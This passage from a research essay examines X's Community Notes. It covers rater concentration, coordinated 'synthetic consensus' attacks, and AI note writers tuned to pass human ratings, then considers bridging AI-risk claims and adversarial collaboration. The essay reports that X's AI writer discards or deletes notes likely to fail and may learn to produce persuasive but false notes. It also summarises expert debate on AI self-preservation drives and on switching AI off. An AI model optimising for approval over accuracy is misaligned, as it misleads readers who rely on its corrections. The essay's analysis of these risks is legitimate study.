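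The same problem came up before the American midterms of November 2026. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, looked at posts on X that made false claims about the election and found that 93.1% had no published note. Notes corrected only 13 of the posts, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026).

In one case from that year, as the Associated Press updated its vote count in the Los Angeles mayoral election, a right-wing influencer posted screenshots of the changing numbers as evidence of rigging. Musk helped spread the claim. California's governor, the Associated Press and law enforcement officials all disputed it, and fact-checkers quickly wrote it up. People and AI programs both proposed notes, but none passed. DiResta (2026), who has supported Community Notes since 2022, concludes in *I Built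 an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that the consensus rule makes notes look more legitimate but often keeps well-supported corrections off intensely partisan subjects.

Other companies have adopted the same idea, with less public evidence about the results. In the United States, Meta replaced professional fact-checkers, whom Mark Zuckerberg had called "too politically biased", with Community Notes. The 2026 midterms were the first nationwide vote since that change. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, reviewed how the system performed and concluded that amateur fact-checkers behave differently from professionals. TikTok reported tens of thousands of contributors within the first year of its Footnotes programme, and YouTube has tested notes on videos. Nearly all the research still concerns X, because its data is the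 easiest to get.

### Published notes that disappear

X can stop displaying a published note while people are still rating it. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) followed 437,396 notes from the programme's public launch in late 2022 to July 2024. X displayed 43,782 of them at some point and later stopped displaying 13,202 of those (30.2%).

Some notes may disappear because they passed on a few dozen ratings and a larger audience then found them to be wrong. Chuai and colleagues tested for another cause by sorting raters by how similar their past ratings were to those of the note's author, then comparing ratings before and after the note became public. Ratings surged once a note was visible. People who usually agreed with the author became more supportive, and people who usually disagreed became more hostile. When the team estimated what would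 have happened without this shift, the opponents' negative ratings accounted for a substantial part of the disappearances. Notes on health and politics were more likely to disappear, as were notes on posts by influential accounts.

The pattern looks more like backlash than correction, although the study did not measure whether the notes that disappeared were accurate. It also suggests that agreement among early raters may not last once the whole audience sees the note.

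X now tries to prevent this by briefly delaying notes before showing them and by using a model to predict which notes will lose their status. The 30.2% figure covers the programme up to mid-2024 and may be too high for the current system.

### A few people do most of the rating

The system also relies on fewer people than the number of contributors suggests. Nudo and colleagues found that about 20% of raters supply about 80% of the ratings. This is common on social media, but it matters here because the most active raters differ from the rest. On the subset of posts whose authors had a known party leaning, they were considerably more polarised. They also repeatedly rated notes on the same authors' posts, much more often than expected by chance.

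Nudo and colleagues then removed some of the busiest raters from the data and ran X's published algorithm again. Removing even a small fraction changed which notes passed, and they report that whether a note passes often depends on a few dozen people. This sensitivity test doesn't show whether the notes that changed status were good or bad, and removing any very active rater would have some effect. Still, depending on so few people is a weakness in a verdict meant to represent agreement between two large camps.

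X has a safeguard aimed at this problem. According to Selvam and colleagues, it recalculates each note's score without the most active 0.1% of raters, and a note that then scores too low has to collect more ratings. If X counts everyone who has ever rated a note, 0.1% would be about 1,300 people, so the rule should catch notes that depend on a few dozen very active raters. It doesn't remove the influence of the many thousands just below the cut-off, who are still far more active than average.

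### Has bridging made raters fairer, or more conformist?

Alimohammadi and colleagues found that after X began rewarding agreement with its verdicts in September 2022, the smaller camp's share of raters fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and its members' average distance from the centre fell from 0.52 to 0.41 on the viewpoint scale. Controversial posts also attracted fewer notes relative to other posts after the change, whereas a fact-checking system needs them to attract more.

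New members might have caused the shift in viewpoints, so Alimohammadi and colleagues compared people who had been rating before October 2022 with people who joined in the following three months. The two groups' viewpoint factors moved differently, by 0.053 on average, and chance alone would rarely produce such a gap. This supports the researchers' view that the earlier raters were adapting to the reward, but 0.053 is small compared with a typical viewpoint factor of around 0.5.

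One proposal is for X to stop rewarding raters for agreeing with the verdict. It would instead give more weight to raters whose ratings are predictable once the model accounts for their viewpoint and leniency, so a person could disagree with every verdict and keep their influence. This method predicted unseen ratings better than X's algorithm did, but that doesn't show it is more accurate, since a person can be consistently wrong.

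Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, are more positive about an earlier change, the programme's switch from its pilot rule to bridging on 28 February 2022. They compared the eight months before the switch with the seven months after, using 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors. After the switch, the viewpoint factors of both raters and notes clustered less sharply into two camps.

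Since those factors come from X's own model, the team also mapped who rated whose notes well or badly. A score for how cleanly contributors split into two opposing groups fell from 0.74 to 0.65, while the share of negative interactions rose from 32% to 39%. Contributors disagreed with each other more often but less along party lines. The results were similar for people who took part in both periods.

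These two sets of findings can both be right. Bertani and colleagues' data stops on 30 September 2022, the day before the cut-off that Alimohammadi and colleagues use, so the two teams studied different changes. But both teams also saw a similar movement of viewpoint factors towards the centre and interpreted it in opposite ways, and more data of this kind won't show which interpretation is right.

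To get an outside judgment of quality, Bertani and colleagues had ten evaluators rate 80 notes from before the switch to bridging and 80 from after, without going through X's system. The later notes scored higher on average (28.8 against 15.5), but with so few notes the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.155). Overall, there is decent evidence that raters' behaviour became less partisan after the switch, but only weak evidence that the notes got better.

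Bertani and colleagues suggest that negative ratings rose because contributors were trying to earn the right to write notes, and spotting a flaw is easier than verifying a source. This is doubtful because, according to Alimohammadi and colleagues, X introduced that incentive in September 2022, so it could explain at most the last month of Bertani and colleagues' data.

### Coordinated raters

Because the algorithm infers viewpoints from ratings, a coordinated group could try to look like a politically diverse crowd and then support the same note, producing what Selvam and colleagues call "synthetic consensus". The researchers, from Stanford University and X, simulated this using real data from January 2025. Fewer than ten coordinated ratings would have pushed up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores over the publication threshold. No note that raters had clearly rejected could have crossed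 the threshold with so few ratings.

The percentage applies only to the central formula, and X has other defences. X looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes together. In response to this research, it also began calculating a second score from only the ratings it had asked contributors to give. If the two scores differ too much, X doesn't show the note. This makes an attack harder because the attackers can't choose which of their accounts X will ask. Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes, which helps explain why the fix went live before the paper came out, but it also means the description of X's defences comes largely from X.

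Blocking a good note may take less effort than getting a bad one published. A note stays hidden unless enough raters agree on it, so opponents only have to prevent a consensus. Mohammadi and colleagues review simulations with more than 15,000 artificial datasets, in which even a small fraction of biased or careless raters could stop helpful notes from being published. Extra checks against false consensus don't solve that problem, and Selvam and colleagues acknowledge that some of these checks delay publication.

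### AI programs now write about half the notes

X's main response to slow and patchy coverage has been to let AI write notes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025), written by academics and X staff, makes the case for this. It argues that trust in a note depends on who evaluates it, not who drafted it, so AI can write notes as long as people rate them. It also warns that language models might learn to write persuasive but wrong notes, human writers might lose interest, notes might all start to sound alike, and the volume of notes might overwhelm the raters.

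The first AI writer joined in September 2025. R Street Institute, an American think tank, followed the programme through March 2026 and counted 31,464 notes by 24 AI accounts, or 7.4% of all notes written. Because AI notes passed more often than others, they made up 13.9% of published notes. In the first three weeks of May, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of the notes visible on X, according to the news site Indicator. By June, a single system, which X's team calls the Community Writer, wrote 52% of published notes.

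Indicator had described power over Community Notes as passing to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers", but DiResta later found that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the programme. This is in tension with the original promise that the platform wouldn't decide what notes say. X responds that its writer uses the same public interface and faces the same limits as everyone else's, that its code is open, and that human raters still make the decision. Keith Coleman, the X executive in charge of the programme, told Indicator that "people clearly value notes from AI writers".

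AI writing has increased the volume of published notes. Miller and colleagues report that the number published each day rose by 86% between its launch and September 2026. In June, 42% of the posts with a published note had no proposal from a human writer, and another 30% had none from an AI, so people still cover posts that AI writers miss. AI has done less to speed up the rating. R Street Institute found that the median wait between writing a note and its first verdict was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 for human ones.

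X's writer is also built to produce notes that pass. One of its two language models had extra training on which notes people had found helpful. Other models discard drafts that seem unlikely to succeed, and another monitors ratings and deletes notes that are likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. X's quotas also favor AI writers whose notes pass. A writer with a net success rate of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may submit 500.

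This saves volunteers' time, but it gives AI writers a reason to avoid posts the two sides won't agree on, where coverage is already worst. That is an inference from the incentives, and some evidence points against it. R Street Institute found that AI notes passed more often than human ones on political subjects too.

Pass rates for AI and human notes are hard to compare because AI writers work from lists of posts that users have already flagged, while people write about whatever they like. Across all the notes R Street Institute examined, 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes were published. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, made a fairer comparison by running their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Using 108,169 ratings, they compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 notes that people had written on the same posts. The human notes did better, with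 18.0% published compared with 13.1% of the AI notes.

Much of that gap came from timing. X gave AI writers access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, so the human notes usually came first and gathered more than twice as many ratings. When Li and Bakker compared individual ratings instead, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes on the scale from 0 to 1, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. Raters' comments suggested that they found the AI notes more neutral in tone and better sourced.

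Li and Bakker also recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes still scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18, but the difference in how many would have been published was not significant. So a well-built AI writer can match or beat the average volunteer at writing notes both sides will accept. Most of the improvement came from raters in the centre and on the left.

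None of these ratings measures accuracy, so the warning about persuasive but false notes applies here. The check that found 97% of vaccine notes accurate appeared in 2024, when people wrote all the notes and no program was learning what raters like.

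## Whether bridging ranking would work on claims about AI risk

Community Notes places raters and notes on a single line that mostly tracks left-right politics, which suits a dispute about immigration. But if people who fear AI and people who don't are spread across both parties, a note could win approval from left and right while one side of the AI dispute rejected it.

### A second line of disagreement

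Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one line is enough even for the subjects people on X already argue about. They hid 2% of the ratings, fitted the model to the rest, and measured how far its predictions were from the hidden ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Viewpoint numbers per rater and note | Prediction error (root mean square) | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.377 | |
| One | 0.309 | 0.069 |
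| Two | 0.290 | 0.019 |
| Three | 0.289 | 0.001 |

The second number helped about a quarter as much as the first, and the third hardly helped. The hidden ratings matter because a model with an extra number can always fit something, even in noise. When the researchers shuffled the ratings at random, a second number still accounted for half the variation in the notes' viewpoint factors but didn't improve the predictions.

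They also checked that the second number describes a viewpoint and not just a subject. They estimated raters' positions from eight topics, leaving out COVID and Ukraine, then predicted how the same people would rate notes on those two. For both topics the second number improved the predictions more than the first did.

Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the second line as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news organisations, because notes about COVID and Ukraine lie furthest out on it. The evidence for this interpretation is weaker than the evidence for the line itself. They did not measure trust directly, some of the pattern may reflect region or language, and the second line in the COVID and Ukraine test matched this one only loosely.

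To see how often X publishes notes that split people this way, they took the fifth of notes that divided left and right least, kept those with at least 100 ratings, and sorted them into five groups by position on the second line. X had published 71.5% of the notes in the group nearest the middle and 11.7% of those in the group furthest out.

Adding a second line to X's model wouldn't get the missing notes published under the current rule, because their intercepts are low in both versions of the model, and some of them may simply be worse notes. But the one-line model hides a reason for the low ratings. It treats a note as less helpful to raters in general, when people at one end of the second line like it and people at the other end don't.

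### What X's AI notes are about

Some evidence suggests that AI is a promising subject for bridging. Andreou and Sirivianos sorted notes into ten topics by keyword and found 42,665 on AI and technology. X had published 21.7% of these, compared with 10.85% of all notes. Only notes on scams (27.2%) and cryptocurrency (22.2%) had higher publication rates, while the rates for elections and COVID were 7.4% and 9.0%. Notes in the AI and technology category also divided left and right less than the average note did.

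The keywords for the AI topic were "artificial intelligence", "chatgpt", "openai", "deepfake" and "AI" as a separate word. The topic would therefore include a note reading "This image is AI-generated", or a note on any subject that linked to OpenAI's website. The 42,665 notes are not broken down by subject, but fact-checkers often point out generated images, which has little to do with catastrophe.

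The keywords would also miss much of a debate about AI evaluations. Each note was assigned to the first topic it matched, and AI was checked last, so a note about an AI bill in Congress was classified under elections, and one calling a benchmark result "fake" was classified under scams. A note that mentioned METR, Claude or GPT-5 but none of the AI keywords would usually have ended up in "Other", which held 79% of all notes.

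The average could easily be high even if the rate for risk claims were low. If nine tenths of the AI notes were about generated images and X published 23% of those, it could have published only 10% of the rest and the total would still be 21.7%. Andreou and Sirivianos did not look separately at notes about AI evaluations, so any prediction about such notes has to be based on the rule and on what divides people on AI.

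### Parties mostly lean the same way

In American polls, people in both parties worry about AI, Democrats more than Republicans. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll from September. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys, including one by Pew Research Center. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports the largest party gap.

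| View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew, in Roser) | 56% | 49% | 7 |
| AI is advancing too quickly (YouGov, July) | 68% | 56% | 12 |
| AI is developing too quickly (AP-NORC, in Labow) | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| The risks of AI are very serious (YouGov, September) | 53% | 29% | 24 |

The partisan gap depends a lot on the question. Most people in both parties think AI is moving too fast, but Democrats are much more likely to call the risks very serious. The AP-NORC poll found that similar shares of both parties wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. The parties differed more on environmental harm and competition with other countries. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 65% of Americans thought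 the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents.

None of this shows how the concerned and sceptical camps divide by party. Roser cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and takes it to mean that most Americans believe there is such a risk. But a person could reasonably answer "somewhat concerned" whether they put the chance of catastrophe at 2% or 40%. The polls do suggest that a person's party is a poor guide to their camp on AI.

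AI risk could still become a party issue. Pew's headline for its figures was that Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact on jobs. If AI risk became a party issue, the political divide in X's note ratings would match the divide between the AI camps more closely, and fewer notes about AI risk would pass.

### Experts divide over control

Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found two clusters of beliefs. People in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future systems won't have goals of their own, that talk of catastrophe is overstated, and that people can always switch off an AI that misbehaves. People in the other cluster see advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives such as self-preservation.

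Koçak and colleagues found a similar divide in podcast interviews. The main pessimistic argument was that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals differ from people's, would leave no place for humans. Optimists answered that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, or that AI, because people design it, lacks the drives that would make it dangerous. The divide is probably real, since nearly the same one appeared in studies using two quite different methods. The share of people on each side is less certain, because only a tenth of those Field contacted replied and opinions may have changed since early 2025.

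Field's survey also allows a rough bridging exercise on statements about risk. Experts rated their agreement from 1 to 5, and Field reports the averages by occupation. The figures below are the midpoints between the averages for safety researchers and people in industry, converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Industry | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
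| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.25 |

With the 0.3 baseline from the earlier worked example, only the first statement would reach an intercept of 0.40. It is also the one that commits people to the least, because researchers can be "concerned" about a small risk or a large one. (Occupation is only a rough stand-in for camp, and the safety researchers numbered about ten.)

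### What a statement from both camps left out

*The MisAnthropic Statement* (November 2026) accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control, weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for self-serving regulation. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Its signers included Machine Intelligence Research Institute president Nate Soares, several leaders of PauseAI, and Guillaume Verdon, who posts as Beff Jezos. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*, links Verdon to e/acc, a movement that wants faster AI development. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) called the signers a "rare coalition".

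People with very different views of AI can agree on a sharply worded text. But the text attributes the warning about losing control to Anthropic, so a person could sign without believing the warning. People can sign to object to the race if they think the danger is real, or to hypocrisy if they think it is exaggerated. The text gives no probability of catastrophe and cites no evaluation.

This agreement is also weaker evidence of accuracy than it may seem, because neither camp has to give up a belief about AI risk to criticise Anthropic. If both camps dislike the company for different reasons, their biases don't cancel out. A list of signatures leaves out everyone who read the text and refused to sign.

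### Three notes on one evaluation

Suppose a company reports that its new model broke into nine out of ten simulated corporate networks, and a post about the result spreads on X. Contributors propose three notes:

- Attempts: "The model had ten attempts at each network, and the company counted any success."
- Validity: "Nobody was defending these networks, so the test doesn't measure the ability to break into a real company."
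- Danger: "This result shows that the model could cause a catastrophe."

The table uses invented ratings for the two AI camps, with the same baseline of 0.3 and threshold of 0.40, and no penalties. For the party bridge, it assumes that Democrats and Republicans contain the same mix of the two camps. Both parties therefore give each note the same average rating, so the political line explains none of the variation in ratings, and each note's intercept is its overall average rating minus 0.3.

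| Note | Average from concerned raters | Average from sceptical raters | Intercept, bridge between AI camps | Intercept, party bridge, 80% of raters concerned | Intercept, party bridge, 80% of raters sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Validity | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Danger | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.44 | −0.04 |

The attempts note passes every time. Bridging between the AI camps rejects both the danger note and the validity note. Bridging between the parties passes the danger note if most raters are concerned and the validity note if most are sceptical. On a question that doesn't divide the parties, party bridging works as an ordinary majority vote, but readers would still see the result presented as agreement between people who usually disagree.

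X's model could in principle learn the division between the AI camps from ratings, but it is unlikely to, because it fits a single axis of disagreement to everything people rate, and AI and technology notes make up only 1.8% of the notes that Andreou and Sirivianos analysed. Their results for a second axis suggest that X would leave most notes that split the AI camps unpublished but would publish some.

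On X, the attempts note would probably pass if enough people rated it, because anyone can check it against the company's report and nobody has to change their mind about AI to accept it. A link to that report would also help. Andreou and Sirivianos cite research by Solovev and Pröllochs (2025) in which the odds of a "helpful" rating were 2.33 times as high for notes with an external source.

Publishing the model's success rate wouldn't settle much. If each attempt had a 20% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the model would get into a network at least once in ten tries about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A sceptic can point out that the model usually fails, and a concerned reader can answer that a real attacker may get ten tries. They agree about the number but disagree about validity, that is, whether single or repeated attempts are the right measure.

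The validity note probably wouldn't pass unless sceptics heavily outnumbered concerned raters, and a note defending the test would probably need the reverse. Cutting everything after "Nobody was defending these networks" could improve the validity note's chances by turning it into a second measurement claim, which both camps could accept. Readers would then have to decide for themselves whether the test was realistic. Contributors who want their notes published have a reason to make such cuts.

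The danger note would probably fail as well. Sceptics would dislike it, and careful people in the concerned camp might say that no single test can show so much. "Catastrophe" also means different things to different readers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. The survey's definition of a catastrophic outcome included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of such an outcome within five years if governments and organisations took no further precautions. A note could quote that finding accurately and still mislead a reader who took "catastrophic" to mean human extinction.

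Raters would never see some of the disputed steps in an argument, because people leave them unstated. In the interviews that Koçak and colleagues analysed, speakers stated 91% of their factual premises but only about two-thirds of their causal ones. A post may report a score and leave readers to infer the danger. A contributor can then easily correct the score, but not the inference, because the post never states it.

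### Who would do the rating

A rater can check the note about attempts mostly by reading a technical report patiently, but judging the note about validity requires knowing how companies defend their networks and whether the simulation left out anything important.

Recruiting AI experts would help only partly. In Field's survey, 63% of the experts had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with many different goals would seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. The same was true of 58% for scalable oversight, which covers methods for supervising AI systems that people can't easily check themselves. Safety researchers knew these ideas better but were somewhat less familiar with standard machine-learning concepts. If a panel included both groups, members of each would be approving claims they weren't well placed to judge.

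The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with safety concepts, which Field takes as a reason to explain them better. People may also stop reading about the arguments because they find them unconvincing. Either way, a knowledge test for raters would change how many came from each camp, and sceptics could fairly suspect that a test on safety theory was a way of removing them.

One side of an expert panel might also be very small. Only about ten of Field's respondents were safety researchers, most of them from one Cambridge fellowship programme. Since bridging ranking weights the two sides equally, people from a single programme could control half of the result.

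Notes in small languages can go unpublished because too few people rate them. Andreou and Sirivianos found that notes in Greek script received a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes, and that X published 7.8% of the Greek notes. After they adjusted for the number of ratings, the rate was 11.7%, close to the overall figure, so the low rate was mostly due to a shortage of raters. Technical notes about evaluations could have the same problem, even on a much larger site.

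Lowering the bar for such notes would be risky, because a coordinated group is easiest to assemble in a small, close-knit community. Andreou and Sirivianos recommend recruiting more raters and, where the pool is still too small, using fact-checking that doesn't depend on bridging. For a claim about an evaluation, that could mean publishing the data and letting an outsider repeat the analysis, as ErnestScribbler did with METR's chart. Specialists in the relevant field, such as people who defend company networks, could also judge the validity note. The two camps would have to agree on those specialists before seeing their answer, or the losing side could dismiss them as partisans.

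### Proposals to extend bridging

Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) proposed bridging for recommender systems and governance. Applying it to technical disputes would require the model to represent the relevant disagreement, and the simplest way to do that is to add dimensions. X says in its documentation that it expects to do this as its data grows.

Andreou and Sirivianos favour using more than one line but leave open what the rule should then require. Requiring agreement across both lines would be stricter than today's rule, while accepting agreement across either one would be looser. For AI risk, the strict version would stop a party majority from passing the danger note. It would also pass very few notes overall. X publishes 0.45% of the notes on which raters agree across the second line but split left and right. The loose version would let the danger note through whenever the parties agreed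 about it, even if one AI camp strongly objected.

A site could avoid choosing by showing the split, for example by telling readers that raters concerned about AI risk found a note helpful and sceptical raters didn't. This would be more informative than hiding the note, but it wouldn't settle the dispute, and people might start rating notes to make their camp's position visible.

Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), also cited by Andreou and Sirivianos, add a quality score for each rater so that the system needs fewer ratings and is harder to manipulate. But they still place viewpoints on a single line, so their version would have the same trouble with AI camps that cross party lines.

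*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) applies bridging to scientists' reputations and replaces ratings with citations. A paper earns its authors credit equal to the sum of ρ · b over everyone who cites or uses it. Here ρ is how much the system trusts the person citing, and b is a bridging weight. The weight is 1 for a person outside the paper's research communities. For a person inside a community of n members it is

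b = b_min + (1 − b_min) · n_min / (n + n_min)

so b stays close to 1 in a very small community and falls towards b_min in a large one. With b_min at 0.2 and n_min at 10, a citation from inside a community of ten counts 0.6 and one from inside a community of 990 counts about 0.21. A large group therefore gains little by citing itself, while researchers in a tiny field, who have few outsiders to cite them, lose less.

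On AI risk, bridging ranking could reward a paper that both safety researchers and their critics use. But researchers often cite a paper in order to attack it, and the formula doesn't account for whether a citation is approving. A paper that the other camp cited only as a bad example would earn its authors full credit. Researchers far from a field may also misunderstand it. The trust term ρ is meant to help with that, since trust spreads outwards from a starting set of trusted people, but someone has to choose that set, and the two AI camps would probably choose different people.

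## How adversarial collaboration works, and its record in other sciences

Bridging ranking finds claims that both camps already accept, but it adds no evidence about the claims they dispute. If concerned and sceptical raters disagree about whether breaking into an undefended network measures anything important, more ratings won't help, but an experiment might. But each camp would design a different experiment and then find fault with the other's. In an adversarial collaboration, the opponents design an experiment together before either side knows the result.

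The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who gave the method its name, had seen that ordinary experiments do little to change an opponent's mind. In the lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, he recalls a long disagreement with his colleague Anne Treisman. He kept designing experiments to prove her wrong, and she kept finding ways to explain the results. She finally designed a critical test of his view, and he agreed to it. The results came out as she had expected, but he rejected them. Kahneman calls this the "15-point effect", as though people became 15 IQ points cleverer when faced with a result they dislike. Neither changed their mind, and they took another eight years to publish the experiments.

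### The procedure

Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, turned the idea into a protocol. They presented the method as new, then corrected themselves four months later in an *Erratum* (2001). Edwin Locke had told them that he, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had already used it in the 1980s, when Latham and Erez disagreed about goal-setting. The protocol works roughly like this:

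1. The opponents state their disagreement in terms both accept. If it runs deep, they appoint an arbiter whom both trust.
2. They design a study together. Each side predicts the result, names findings that would change its mind at least a little, and explains how it would interpret a result it doesn't expect. The arbiter writes all of this down.
3. The arbiter collects the data and keeps control of it.
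4. Each side may propose one more study, because whoever dislikes the first result will usually think of something it missed.
5. Everyone publishes a single paper. If they still disagree, each side adds its own discussion, at a length they agreed beforehand. If one side backs out, the arbiter can publish with the other.

Writing down interpretations in advance leaves less room for the 15-point effect, and the extra study gives each side one chance to act on it. The protocol also calls for strict deadlines because delays tend to cause quarrels.

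Cory Clark and Philip Tetlock, who founded the Adversarial Collaboration Project at the University of Pennsylvania, have since argued for using the method much more widely. Clark (2022) cites research in which scientists' theories and politics affected how they judged other people's work, and in which they picked methods that suited their conclusions. Preregistration, or publishing the analysis plan before collecting data, stops a team from changing its analysis after seeing the results, but the team can still choose a measure that favours its theory. An opponent who has to approve the design can object to that measure. Arbiters who spoke to Isch, Tetlock and Clark for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025) had seen opponents do this. They could see what each team would have done alone, and thought the teams would have reached confident and contradictory results.

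The 2001 study illustrates both the procedure and its limits. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had given people a description of Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice. Most people thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman thought people were judging by how closely Linda resembled a typical feminist. Ralph Hertwig suspected that the wording misled them, at least when the question asked how many of 100 such women fitted each description. "Bank tellers and active feminists" can mean everyone in either group, as in "friends and colleagues".

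Hertwig proposed a clearer phrase, "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement". Kahneman accepted it but predicted that people would still make the mistake. Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, ran three experiments in which separate groups of students estimated each number. The experiments differed in how many unrelated categories, such as "high school teachers", the students also had to estimate.

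| Experiment | Unrelated categories | Bank tellers | Both, with "and" | Both, with "and are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, joint design | 1 | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Second, Hertwig's proposal | 0 | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Third, Kahneman's proposal | 5 | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

With the clearer phrase, the mistake persisted in the first and third experiments and vanished in the second, a pattern nobody had predicted. Kahneman concluded that the first and third experiments had "conclusively rejected" the ambiguity explanation. Hertwig replied that it explained the second experiment well and that it was too early to rule it out in the others. Each conceded something, but they still disagreed when the project ended. Twenty years later, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the study with 1,032 people in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* and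 found no support for the ambiguity explanation. But FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists the outcome as mixed because a second story, about a man called James, didn't produce the mistake.

### Two disputes that came close to settlement

The best-known success concerns money and happiness. In 2010 Kahneman and Angus Deaton used more than 450,000 survey responses to argue that day-to-day happiness rises with income only up to about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth reported that average happiness kept rising well past $200,000. He had prompted 33,391 employed Americans on their phones, typically three times a day, to rate how they felt.

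In *Income and emotional well-being*, Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) began by agreeing that both studies had tried to measure the same thing, that both had produced valid results, and that the phone ratings were the better measure. They then had to explain how both patterns could exist in the same data. They hypothesized that, as income grows, happiness levels off for an unhappy minority and keeps rising for everyone else.

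They also decided where the levelling-off should appear. Kahneman and Deaton's plateau began at or below $90,000, or about $97,000 after inflation, so the team compared incomes below and above $100,000. For people at the 15th percentile of happiness, the slope of happiness against the logarithm of income fell from 1.90 below that line to 0.34 above it, too small to distinguish from zero. At the 30th percentile, the slope barely changed (1.33 and 1.21). At the 85th percentile, happiness rose faster above $100,000 than below. The slowdown among the least happy people and the faster rise among the happiest roughly offset each other in the average, which is why Killingsworth had seen a steady rise.

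Both sides had therefore missed something. Kahneman and Deaton had asked yes-or-no questions about the previous day, and people with high incomes averaged 89% of the maximum score for positive feelings. Such questions can distinguish unhappy people from the rest, but not happy people from very happy ones. This is a failure of construct validity, because what the researchers called a happiness scale mostly measured unhappiness. Killingsworth had looked only at averages.

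The agreement has limits. Deaton didn't take part, and the team admits it was lucky to find the two studies matching so closely. The effects are also small, with median happiness at $15,000 and $250,000 differing by about five points out of 100. Neither side had to accept that its data were wrong, which must have made it easier to sign a joint paper.

A more recent dispute began with a 2022 paper by Rasha Kardosh and colleagues. People tend to overestimate the share of any group that is rare in a picture. Kardosh's team argued that white Americans did this more for Black faces than for white ones because they knew that Black people are a minority in society. In *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals*, Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues attributed the difference to brightness, since darker faces stand out more against a white background. In their experiments with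 199 people, the difference depended on whether the background was white or black. They got similar results with another 195 people when they replaced the faces with light and dark grey discs.

In June 2026 both camps published a joint study. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues describe in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* how language models extracted the competing claims, helped identify the central disagreements and drafted possible experiments. The researchers then refined these into two preregistered experiments that varied both which ethnic group was rare in the picture and which was rare in the participants' own communities. If brightness were the whole explanation, a participant's community shouldn't matter, but people overestimated a group more when it was also a minority where they lived.

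The two camps' confidence in the key hypotheses converged after they saw the results. This is better evidence that they accepted the results than a polite joint statement would be. It is unclear how much the AI contributed, because the team didn't compare this project with an ordinary adversarial collaboration.

Mellers and Yuan's team also suggests that an AI tool can serve as an impartial observer, which would make the process seem fairer, but that depends on who is using it. Replication Index's *Scoring Adverserial Collaborations* (2026) argues that AI makes a good referee because it has no stake in who wins. The post's author was one of the two opponents in a statistical dispute and asked ChatGPT to referee it. ChatGPT scored it 5–4 in the author's favor and advised against replying to the other side again. As with a human arbiter, both sides should choose the AI arbiter and agree on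 its instructions.

### Agreement on the data, but not on the answer

Other projects have produced data that both sides accept but have not settled the dispute. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*, asked whose political beliefs are most rigid. Some of the team had argued that conservatives are more rigid, others that left and right are equally rigid, and others that the extremes are more rigid than the centre. A moderator who had not taken a side in earlier work analysed the data.

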